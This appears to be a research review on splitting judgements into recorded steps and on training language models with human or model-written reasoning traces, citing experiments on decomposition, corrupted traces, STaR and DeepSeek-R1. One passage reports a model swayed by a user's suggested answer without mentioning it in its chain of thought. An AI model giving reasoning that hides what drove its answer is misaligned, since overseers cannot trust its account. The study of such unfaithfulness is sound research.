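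| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Error factor, whole | Error factor, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
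| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting the judgement improved estimates for five of the six large quantities, though only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant. It worsened estimates for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but they got that number by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

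The question about Argentina shows how splitting can backfire. One of its parts was the population of the United States, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of about two. Estimates of each part varied as widely as estimates of the answer, so people were multiplying their answers to several questions that were no easier than the original.

Splitting a judgement doesn't reduce overconfidence much either. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, programming students estimated how long their own projects would take and how sure they were. Almost half of the actual times fell in ranges the students had given about a 1% chance, whether they had estimated the whole project or its parts.

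Splitting has produced some better results in forecasting tasks. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which the forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes at length, describes an experiment in which people predicted a series of figures more accurately after estimating its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. But the reviewers found surprisingly few studies with a control group, and they thought many proposals for splitting rested on faith or on the audit trail it leaves. They also cite Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole, or when the extra judgements tire people out.

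### Do the recorded steps do the work?

An audit trail is valuable if it shows where the answer came from. Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller has argued that factored cognition can guarantee that it does. If no step has access to the larger context, information can reach the conclusion only through the record, so the record must be complete and the recorded steps must have caused the conclusion.

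Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested the idea on a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. In one, it wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In another, it wrote smaller questions and answered them in one continuous text. In a third, it answered each smaller question separately, without seeing the original. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, it would be asked separately when each band formed, and would then compare the dates in a final step.

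| | Ordinary chain of thought | Smaller questions, one text | Smaller questions, answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake was inserted in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Loss of accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separating the steps reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning. With the question-and-answer format alone, the model was more easily swayed than with an ordinary chain of thought. This supports Stuhlmüller's view that separating the steps matters more than how they are formatted. But the model still lost 9 points with the steps separated. The suggestion is still visible when the question is split and when the answers are combined, so it can bias, for example, the choice of what to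 ask.

Separation also lowered accuracy by about 4 points in that experiment, and the loss can be far larger. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which 21 fairly small models solved mathematics problems in stages. The tests compared stages that received only the previous stage's output with stages that also received the original problem. The largest loss from withholding the problem was 40.5 points, for a Google model with 12 billion parameters. It solved 15.0% of problems when the later stages did not receive the original problem, 55.5% when they did, and 79.5% in a single pass.

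The loss depended heavily on what the stages wrote down. For the problem "Anna has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. How many does Ben have?", a stage that lists the quantities might pass on only a 12, a 3 and the question about Ben, which doesn't show whether to multiply or divide. In a three-stage version, instructing the first stage to keep the relationships between the quantities reduced the same model's loss from 36.5 points to 7. Bu and colleagues tested only mathematics thoroughly, and saw smaller losses on the one other task they could measure cleanly. Still, it is striking that so much information can be lost from problems that are only a few lines long and entirely explicit.

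Splitting can also work spectacularly well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi in over a million moves without a single mistake. Each call to a model made one move, and the system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If a call is right with probability *p* and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

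pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, a run that uses a single call per move would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of error to about one in a hundred million per move, so a run of a million moves succeeds about 99% of the time.

This is possible because the researchers supplied the division into steps, and because the positions of the discs contain all the information about earlier moves that the next call needs. Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. The film reviews had neither advantage of the puzzle. A few quotations did not capture what mattered in the text, and Ought's judges on average gave most claims, including the false ones, a better than even chance of being true, so adding more judges of the same kind would only have made such mistakes more certain.

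Keeping everything together can also cause mistakes. According to *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), models that reliably solve certain tasks one at a time make more mistakes when given several in a single prompt, even when the text fits easily in the context window. However, those tasks were separate to begin with, so splitting them loses nothing.

### Judgements that don't come apart

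Philosophers and psychologists call knowledge tacit when people can use it but can't fully state it. The strongest objection to splitting a judgement into recorded steps is that much judgement is tacit, so people will write down the parts they can name and lose the rest. Wilson and Schooler suspected that something similar happened when students gave reasons for liking a jam.

Some recent evidence comes from automatic grading, in which developers use language models to mark other models' answers, either as a whole or against separate criteria. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), four models judged how well reference material supported an answer. On one dataset, all four were more accurate when they judged the answer as a whole, by 7 to 16 points, and the gap came from answers with only partial support. On a second dataset, judging the whole answer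 was more accurate by a smaller margin, and on a third, splitting the judgement was at least as accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) offers a plausible reason why splitting might hurt, which is that it makes omissions harder to notice. Every claim in an answer can pass its own check while the answer leaves out half of what it should say. Ought's judges similarly overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 false claims they accepted at the middling setting.

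Splitting doesn't reliably bring automatic graders closer to people either. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) finds no consistent advantage for separate criteria, and attributes some of the variation to how the scores are combined. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model split the criteria and rewrote the unclear ones. The graders then agreed more with one another but not with human judges, so their consistency alone would have wrongly suggested an improvement.

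Tacit judgement may still survive a split. Bu and colleagues recovered most of a large loss with one better instruction, and Ought thought that longer arguments, and rebuttals in the expert's own words, would have prevented some of its failures. The objection is strongest when nobody knows in advance what the next step will need, because then nobody can write the instruction. Checking steps one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, since each may be sound given what its author could see.

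Stuhlmüller's argument also covers less than it seems to, because the recorded steps in the film-review experiment produced the panel's verdict but not the expert's opinion. The expert read the whole review, settled on a claim, and then built the argument for it. A model trained on the judges' work would learn to assess single steps, but one trained on the experts' arguments would learn to find support for a conclusion it already had.

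## How do changes in the record carry over into the model?

A model that imitates the arguments of Ought's experts gets the text but not the order in which the experts did their thinking. A short derivation shows what a perfect imitator would learn from such records, and recent experiments show where real models differ from that imitator.

### What a perfect imitator would learn

Let *x* be a problem, *z* the thinking someone does about it, *y* the answer they reach and *r* the record they leave. Among people who have to record their thinking, a particular combination occurs with probability

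P(z, y, r | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) × P(r | x, z, y),

where the vertical bar means "given". The factors are how often people think about the problem in this way, how often such thinking leads to this answer, and how often they then write this record. Let S stand for the same probabilities among people who work in silence.

The dataset contains *x*, *r* and *y*, but never *z*. A model gives each record and answer a probability Q(r, y | x), and imitation training adjusts its weights to make the average logarithm of that probability, E[log Q(r, y | x)], as high as possible. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write this as a sum over the individual pieces of text, each given the problem and everything before it, which comes to the same thing. To find the best possible Q, split the average in two:

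E[log Q(r, y | x)] = E[log P(r, y | x)] − E[log (P(r, y | x) / Q(r, y | x))].

The model has no influence on E[log P]. The term after the minus sign is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q is from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training therefore gets its best possible score when

Q(r, y | x) = P(r, y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z) × P(r | x, z, y),

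where the sum runs over every way of thinking *z* that could have produced that record and answer. A perfect imitator writes what people write when they have to record their thinking, in the same proportions.

Reactivity makes P(z | x) differ from S(z | x) if recording leads people to approach the problem differently. It also affects P(y | x, z) if recording makes the same approach work less well. Omission and fabrication affect P(r | x, z, y), because *r* may leave out parts of *z* or include steps that were not in *z*. This factor depends on *y* because people may write or tidy the record after they know the answer. A model can get a perfect score only by reproducing all of these distortions.

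The formula also sums over *z*, so it gives the same result for two groups of people who think differently but write the same things. For the same reason, it doesn't require the model's computation to resemble anyone's thinking.

If the dataset's builders keep each record with probability A(x, r, y), the perfect imitator's distribution becomes proportional to P(r, y | x) × A(x, r, y). This selection also changes the mix of problems, since a problem whose records are rarely kept will rarely appear in the dataset.

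### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people try a problem that they can solve either step by step or by insight. When they work silently, half use each approach, and 60% of the stepwise solvers and 80% of the insight solvers succeed. When they have to record their thinking, 800 work step by step, and 60% still succeed. The other 200 rely on insight, but only 40% succeed. Data collectors keep the correct records and then check that each one explains every step. All 480 correct stepwise records pass, but only 20 of the 80 correct insight records do.

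| | Stepwise | By insight | Stepwise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions in silence | 500 × 60% = 300 | 500 × 80% = 400 | 43% |
| Correct solutions while recording | 800 × 60% = 480 | 200 × 40% = 80 | 86% |
| Correct records that pass the check | 480 | 80 × 25% = 20 | 96% |

A perfect imitator of the silent solvers' successes would use insight more than half the time, while one trained on the final dataset would use it 4% of the time, even if every record in that dataset were accurate.

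Much of the change comes from two kinds of reactivity acting together: people change their approach, and insight becomes less reliable. Stepwise solutions would make up 75% of correct solutions if only the approach changed, and 60% if only the reliability of insight fell.

Fabrication could produce almost the same dataset. Suppose the 60 people whose insight records fail the check know about the check in advance and invent a tidy derivation after seeing the answer. All 560 correct records then pass, and 540 of them, again 96%, look stepwise. The collectors could not tell from the text whether the check had removed the insight records or led people to disguise them.

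The figures are invented, and real tasks may not behave this way. For example, Gilhooly and colleagues found that talking barely affected performance on verbal insight problems. The derivation is also too simple. A model that perfectly imitated the correct records would never get this problem wrong, because those records contain only correct answers. Real models learn from limited data and have to handle problems outside it, and the formula doesn't specify which features of the records they will carry over.

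### Traces from the wrong problem

Researchers can test this by training models on deliberately corrupted traces. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example had a maze, a trace and a correct route. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, and listed each cell as the algorithm considered it, so the researchers could check a model's traces line by line. For a second dataset, they shuffled the traces between examples, so each maze was paired with a trace from a different maze.

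The model trained on swapped traces found slightly more routes than the model trained on correct ones, and both did far better than a model trained on routes alone. The gap was much larger between two models trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls and tested on an unfamiliar, cave-like type of maze. The one trained on swapped traces scored 95.4%, compared with 62.1% for the one trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

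The models did inherit the record, even though this result looks like evidence that the record doesn't matter. When traces have nothing to do with their problems, the formula reduces to P(r) × P(y | x), so a perfect imitator would write a trace for some random maze and then give the right route for this one. The models did roughly that. The experiment shows that models can give good answers after a useless record, not that they ignore what they train on.

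Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the traces helps more than correctness. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. They also continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the route. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with scattered walls, success on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Later training can thus undo some of what a model learned from good records.

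Some of the same researchers then found a task on which swapped traces were worse than no traces. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated word problems in which a program can check every step. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time.

| Correct answers after training on | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
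|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes of the type used in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Word problems, up to 15 operations | 87.6% | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Word problems, exactly 15 operations | 24.7% | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| Word problems, 20 operations | 18.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% |

With swapped traces, the model solved nearly all problems of up to four operations, apparently without help from the text. It solved 82% to 96% of those with five to seven operations, but its accuracy fell to 30% at eleven and about 20% at fifteen, which is close to guessing. The results may differ from those for the mazes because a model can work out a route move by move while writing the answer, whereas the answer to a word problem is a single number that it has to work out beforehand.

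Partly nonsensical records can still be useful for training. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the text of the first 30% of sentences in every training trace, the model solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as without traces, although none of its own traces passed the check. The model trained only on correct traces still wrote invalid traces for 0.5% of its correct answers on 15-operation problems and 31.6% on 23-operation problems.

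Both studies used models that were far smaller than commercial ones and had no previous knowledge of language. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from a model with 8 billion parameters, but its pretraining makes those results harder to interpret.

### Random errors and consistent habits

Larger models can tolerate a surprising number of errors in their training traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long mathematical traces from another model, after damaging the traces in various ways. The table gives average scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

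| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

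(The published table gives 56.7 for the original model, but its four scores average 54.2, which is also the figure in the text.)

The model trained on wrong answers lost about a quarter of the 12-point gain, so Li and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. The loss is hard to measure precisely, because most of it comes from a competition with 30 problems, of which that model solved nine and the model trained on correct answers solved twelve.

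The results for random digits suggest a more specific explanation. If 70% of digits are random, the right digit still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left untouched, plus a tenth of the random 70% by chance), while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will still get the digit right if it picks the most likely one. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the model can't tell which is right. Random mistakes can therefore cancel out across a dataset, unlike a mistake that most people make in the same way.

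Consistent habits in the training traces carried over to the model even when they made no sense. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of the model's responses began with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two-thirds of their steps deleted, the model used such words 45 times as often as the original model but was no more accurate.

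Puduppully and colleagues found the same effect with a habit that looks more like good judgement, computing only the quantities a problem requires. Models trained on traces with this habit almost always followed it, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of planning. When every training trace computed everything in the problem, only 40% of the model's traces at 15 operations contained nothing unnecessary, close to the 38% of problems that had nothing unnecessary to compute.

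The proportions do not always carry over exactly. When a tenth of the training traces were free of padding, a perfect imitator would have written about 44% of its traces without any (the 38%, plus a tenth of the remainder). The model wrote 74% without padding. This may be because the researchers had it choose the most likely next piece of text every time, and there are many ways to order a padded trace, each individually unlikely. A real model might therefore use the stepwise approach more or less often than the 96% in the invented example, depending on how it chooses its words.

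Yu and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model not simply imitating the traces it was trained on. They had a model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained other models on one set or the other. Training on the wrong traces raised one model's accuracy on the same problems from 13.1% to 34.6%, although a perfect imitator of those traces would get these problems wrong every time. The same model reached 36.4% when trained on correct traces. On other mathematics problems, the models trained on wrong traces were on average 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones.

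They infer that models mainly learn ways of working from long traces, such as splitting up a problem and keeping a derivation going, and apply them to knowledge they already have. This is plausible because the same model wrote both sets of traces, so they shared its habits and differed mainly in whether they reached the right answer. A wrong answer may also come from a single slip in an otherwise sound attempt. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*, argue, without experiments, that chain of thought is imitation and is limited by the training traces. If so, the limit does not depend on whether the answers in those traces are correct.

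This makes an occasional false step in human records less worrying than a change in how most people work. If one author invents a reason for one centaur, it will probably have little effect. But if most authors give a tidy reason for every choice because the format demands it, that is the sort of habit these models picked up.

### Steps that never reached the page

People usually omit steps consistently too, since they tend to skip what they find obvious. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls such a jump a thought leap, and reports that removing steps from a set of mathematical solutions lowered the accuracy of models trained on it by up to 27.83% and slowed their learning.

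The researchers then tried to repair existing datasets. They deleted one to three steps from complete solutions and trained a model to find the gaps and restore the missing steps. They used this model to fill gaps in a large collection of solutions, and training on the result raised another model's average score from 43.9% to 49.7%. A smaller model trained on the same collection gained 3.4 points when the new steps filled detected gaps, but only 0.6 when steps were added at random places.

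Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that textbook solutions to hard problems leave out the whole search, a much larger omission than a skipped line of algebra. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts with a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line. A line turns around one of the points until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and the process continues forever. Can the starting line and pivot be chosen so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often?

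The solution to the windmill problem takes a few sentences. It starts with a line that has about half of the points on each side. The line keeps that balance as it turns, so whenever it is parallel to another line that splits the points the same way, they must be the same line. Every point has such a line through it, so the turning line reaches every point. Only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Many tried standard tools that led nowhere, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. Nothing in the problem suggests starting with a balanced line, and that choice makes sense only after seeing how the line behaves.

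Xiang and colleagues model the true process as a chain that runs from the question through hidden thoughts z₁, z₂, … and then produces the whole solution at once. In the notation used above, P(r | x) can be extremely hard to learn when *r* leaves out *z*, because even the first line of the record depends on discoveries that the record omits. They argue that training should include the search, with its dead ends. Li and colleagues' test with deleted steps supports this. The model trained only on final solutions, which were thoroughly explained but showed no search, scored 5 points below the original model. However, its training texts were also much shorter, which may account for part of the loss.

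Some reasoning can be left out of the record without harming the model trained on it. In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o cut a reasoning model's traces for computer tasks down to the parts relevant to the next action. A model trained on the shortened traces did about as well as one trained on the originals and produced half as much text.

### Guessing the missing thoughts

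A model can try to reconstruct thinking that nobody recorded. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They split mathematical web pages into passages and asked GPT-4o-mini to infer the background knowledge and reasoning behind each one. Then they trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the passages and the inferred thoughts together.

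The thoughts were placed at random before or after each passage. With the thoughts first, the model learned to think and then write, which corresponds to the joint distribution P(z, r). With the passage first, it learned to infer thoughts from finished text, P(z | r), so it could replace GPT-4o-mini as the source of thoughts. In each round, the model proposed several candidate thoughts for a passage, favoured those that best accounted for the text, and trained on the result. It kept improving for at least three rounds.

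The model solved 25.4% of a standard set of mathematics problems after training on pages with thoughts inferred by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and 5.7% after training on the same pages unchanged. Much of this gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's clear writing, since training on its step-by-step paraphrases of the pages gave 19.4%. The inferred thoughts added another 6 points.

Ruan and colleagues show that these thoughts are useful, but not that any author had them. Inferring *z* from a finished *r* is like explaining a choice after making it. The procedure favours thoughts that make the text more predictable, and a good rationalisation can do that as well as the author's actual thoughts. No such method would reveal that MIRI's imagined author got her centaur from a book cover. It would probably produce a plausible reason instead, such as that the forest needed a guardian.

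### Explanations written with the answer known

Reconstructed reasons can also do serious damage. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on its own successful traces, in which it typically tries and rejects many rules. For one variant, they combined 769 of these traces with 1,284 explanations of the correct rule. A language model or a template had produced these explanations with the answer already known, and the researchers put them where the model's thinking would normally go.

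The model trained on traces alone solved 37 of 172 test grids, and the variant solved 9. In 149 of its 172 attempts, the variant began with the words "Solution summary." and stated a rule, and all 149 failed. Nguyen and Trinh suggest that the variant had learned from the explanations to state a rule without exploring. They acknowledge that the two training runs also differed in the number of traces, their maximum length and the batch size, but these differences are unlikely to explain the opening phrase.

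Explanations seem to have done much less harm when they were placed in the ordinary answer text, after the point where thinking normally ends. In a different test set-up, a model trained that way solved 43 grids, compared with 51 for the model without explanations. This is not a clean comparison, because the explanations were mostly of other puzzles. Still, it suggests that a good explanation does harm when a model learns to produce it instead of searching.

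The researchers also tried giving other models the answer to a puzzle as a hint, with instructions never to mention it. One model solved 8 of 16 puzzles that earlier attempts had failed to solve, but all eight correct traces mentioned the hint. A filter for such mentions would also have discarded 9% to 21% of honest traces, so the researchers stopped using hints. Instead, they moved the solved test pair into the examples and asked about one of the original examples. The model then had more information but still had to work out the answer.

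### What a filter keeps

Nguyen and Trinh's main dataset shows how much ordinary filtering can change a set of traces. The model made two attempts at each training puzzle. The researchers kept only traces that finished within the length limit with a correct answer, and removed any that repeated themselves or had phrases such as "best guess" or "I'm stuck" near the end. For each training grid, they kept the shortest remaining trace.

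Each rule is sensible, but together they favour some problems and some ways of working. The model failed on 117 of the 1,076 training grids, so it had no successful trace of its own to learn from on those. When it solved a grid twice, the rule kept the quicker solution, which might have been neater or just a lucky guess. For a later version, the researchers discarded successes that looked like luck. The filter against giving up removed cases in which the model admitted it was guessing but was right.

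A stricter limit on length, set to save computing power, would have removed almost every example of sustained work on a hard problem. Of the 935 training inputs, 619 had correct traces of at most 16,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Only 4 of the 113 harder public evaluation puzzles had correct traces that short. Limiting traces to that length would have reduced the harder puzzles' share of the inputs from about 11% to less than 1%.

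The researchers trained a model on the short traces, and it solved 34 grids, compared with 37 for the main version. This difference is too small to mean much, and the test's limit of 32,000 thinking tokens left little room for the long searches that the filter had removed. The main version itself was hardly better than the untrained model. In a test with twice that limit, it solved 63 grids and the untrained model solved 57, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.49). This is less surprising given the formula, because a model that imitates its own traces already has nearly the right distribution, so only the filter can change it.

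Traces that pass the filter are not all equally good to learn from. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) associates weaker results after training with traces that continue reasoning to little effect after reaching a well-supported answer.

Researchers also can't detect the kind of shift in the invented example, where the filter changed how people solved the problem, by counting solved puzzles. They would have to sort the traces by method before and after filtering, then sort the trained model's traces the same way.

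## Do people's recorded steps teach models better than steps models write themselves?

If models copy the habits in people's records, developers could have models write the records instead. Many have done so since about 2022, mostly because it was cheaper or gave better results, and few cited the psychology of verbal reports.

### Explanations that people wrote

Researchers collected human explanations as training data long before models could write useful ones. In 2007, Omar Zaidan and colleagues had annotators mark the passages in film reviews that justified a positive or negative verdict. Later datasets included written solutions to algebra problems and, in 2018, e-SNLI, for which crowd workers explained why one sentence did or didn't follow from another. The e-SNLI workers saw the right answer before they wrote, so they were justifying it rather than recording how they had reached it.

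Upol Ehsan and colleagues came closer to recording people as they thought. They had people play Frogger, a game in which the player steers a frog across a busy road and a river, and say why they made each move. They then trained a neural network to turn a game position and a move into an explanation of the same kind. A separate program, which had learned to play by trial and error, chose the moves, and the network supplied human-sounding reasons for them. Those reasons played no part in choosing the moves, much like the reasons people gave for choosing a swapped photograph. The researchers were open about this, because they wanted explanations that ordinary users would find satisfying. Although they called their method thinking aloud, the players had to explain their moves, so they were giving directed reports.

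In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) compared human-written and model-written explanations as examples in a prompt. Each prompt contained four to six solved questions with human explanations. For each of these questions, they had Google's PaLM model write 1,024 explanations, kept those that reached the right answer, and replaced the human explanation with one of them. PaLM often answered new questions more accurately with its own explanations in the prompt. On three tasks, including judging whether a film review was positive, it was less accurate with the human explanations than with none.

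The model's explanations weren't necessarily better as reasoning. The results varied a lot from one sampled explanation to the next, and when many samples are compared with one human explanation, some will do better by luck. One question was whether children who are smiling and waving could be frowning. The human explanation, that nobody can smile and frown at once, gives more of a reason than one of the model's, "Smiling and waving is not frowning."

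Another early comparison favoured explanations written by people. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), models received a common-sense question and an explanation, then chose an answer. They did worse with explanations written by models than with those written by crowd workers, and human readers found that the model-written ones less often supplied useful background knowledge. However, crowd workers who know the answer can easily give it away in the explanation, which would help a model without teaching it anything about reasoning.

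Training on explanations of any kind can also make models perform worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that it sometimes did, depending on how difficult the task was.

### Training a model on its own successes

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, which needs only a handful of human explanations to get started. It works in rounds:

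1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every problem in a large set.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in a right answer.
3. For each problem the model got wrong, they give it the right answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. They keep this reasoning if it works, but remove the hint.
4. They train the original model on everything they have kept, and the improved model starts the next round.

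A model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5% on five-option common-sense questions after this training, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. Without the hints, it scored 68.8%. A model about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone, scored 73.0%.

In STaR, the model writes *r* itself. In the notation above, A(x, r, y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the filter checks only the answer. Suppose a model works out 40 of 100 five-option questions and guesses the other 60. It will guess about 12 of those correctly, so about 12 of the 52 traces that pass the filter, or 23%, will contain reasoning that did not lead to the answer.

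The hints give the model the answer before it writes its explanation, just as the crowd workers had the answer before they wrote theirs. Nguyen and Trinh found that such explanations did serious damage when they replaced a model's search. In STaR they helped, perhaps because common-sense questions need little searching.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked people to compare STaR's explanations with human-written ones for the same questions, and the judges preferred STaR's. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from crowd workers, and did not conclude that their small model explained things as well as a person can.

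### Rewards instead of examples

STaR discards most of a model's failed attempts, while reinforcement learning also uses them. OpenAI trained its o1 model with reinforcement learning and announced it in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a math competition for strong American school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to refine its own chain of thought, but did not mention chains written by people.

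In what appears to be the launch video for o1, which the website VoiceTube hosts with automatic captions, an OpenAI researcher says that having humans write out their thought process is the idea that immediately comes to mind. The researcher was surprised that a model could do even better by using reinforcement learning to improve its own chains of thought. In an October 2024 talk called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, Giambattista Parascandolo of OpenAI gave a more practical reason not to rely on human chains: "people don't really write down their inner monologue anywhere". Neither gave figures, so it is hard to know how many human chains OpenAI had tried or how good they were.

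DeepSeek published far more detail about R1-Zero, the first version of R1. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped imitation training and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

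For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

Training then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, within limits that keep the model from changing too abruptly. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and all use the right format, each correct attempt has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is correct, its A is about +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the question.

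During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody gave it examples of this during reinforcement learning.

### DeepSeek's case against human traces

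*DeepSeek-R1* argues against relying on human traces because they are hard to collect in large numbers, they introduce "cognitive biases", and a model that copies them can't do better than the people who wrote them. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), adds that human answers often omit reflection and checking.

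The last argument holds for worked solutions but is much weaker against think-alouds. DeepSeek doesn't specify which biases it means. The ceiling argument applies to a perfect imitator, but real models can do better than the traces they train on, as Yu and colleagues' model did when it learned from incorrect traces. Developers can also start with human traces and then improve the model further with reinforcement learning.

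DeepSeek also claims to have shown that imitation training may impede a model's exploration. R1-Zero did reach a high score without this stage, but testing whether human traces would have held it back would require training a second copy of the model to imitate those traces first, then giving it the same reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero also had human help in learning to reason. According to the supplement, its base model was trained on web pages and e-books that contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many reasoning traces. Some of the web pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek believes this training is why the base model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. If so, much of what R1-Zero tried came from human reasoning, and the reward determined which parts it kept.

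R1 had already changed how others worked by the time *Nature* published the paper in September 2025. One researcher told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential" in reinforcement learning research that year (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025).

### How people shaped the released model

People were more directly involved in training R1. DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve each of thousands of problems several times and kept the correct, readable traces. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained a fresh copy of the base model on this small set before any reinforcement learning.

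DeepSeek chose the first-person style mainly because users tend to find it more engaging. R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided first-person pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. The supplement warns that this vivid style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, because it mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering. Passages from R1 can sound like someone thinking aloud partly because annotators edited the traces to sound that way.

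The published scores show what the starter set did.

| Test | R1-Zero | Base model after the starter set | After reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

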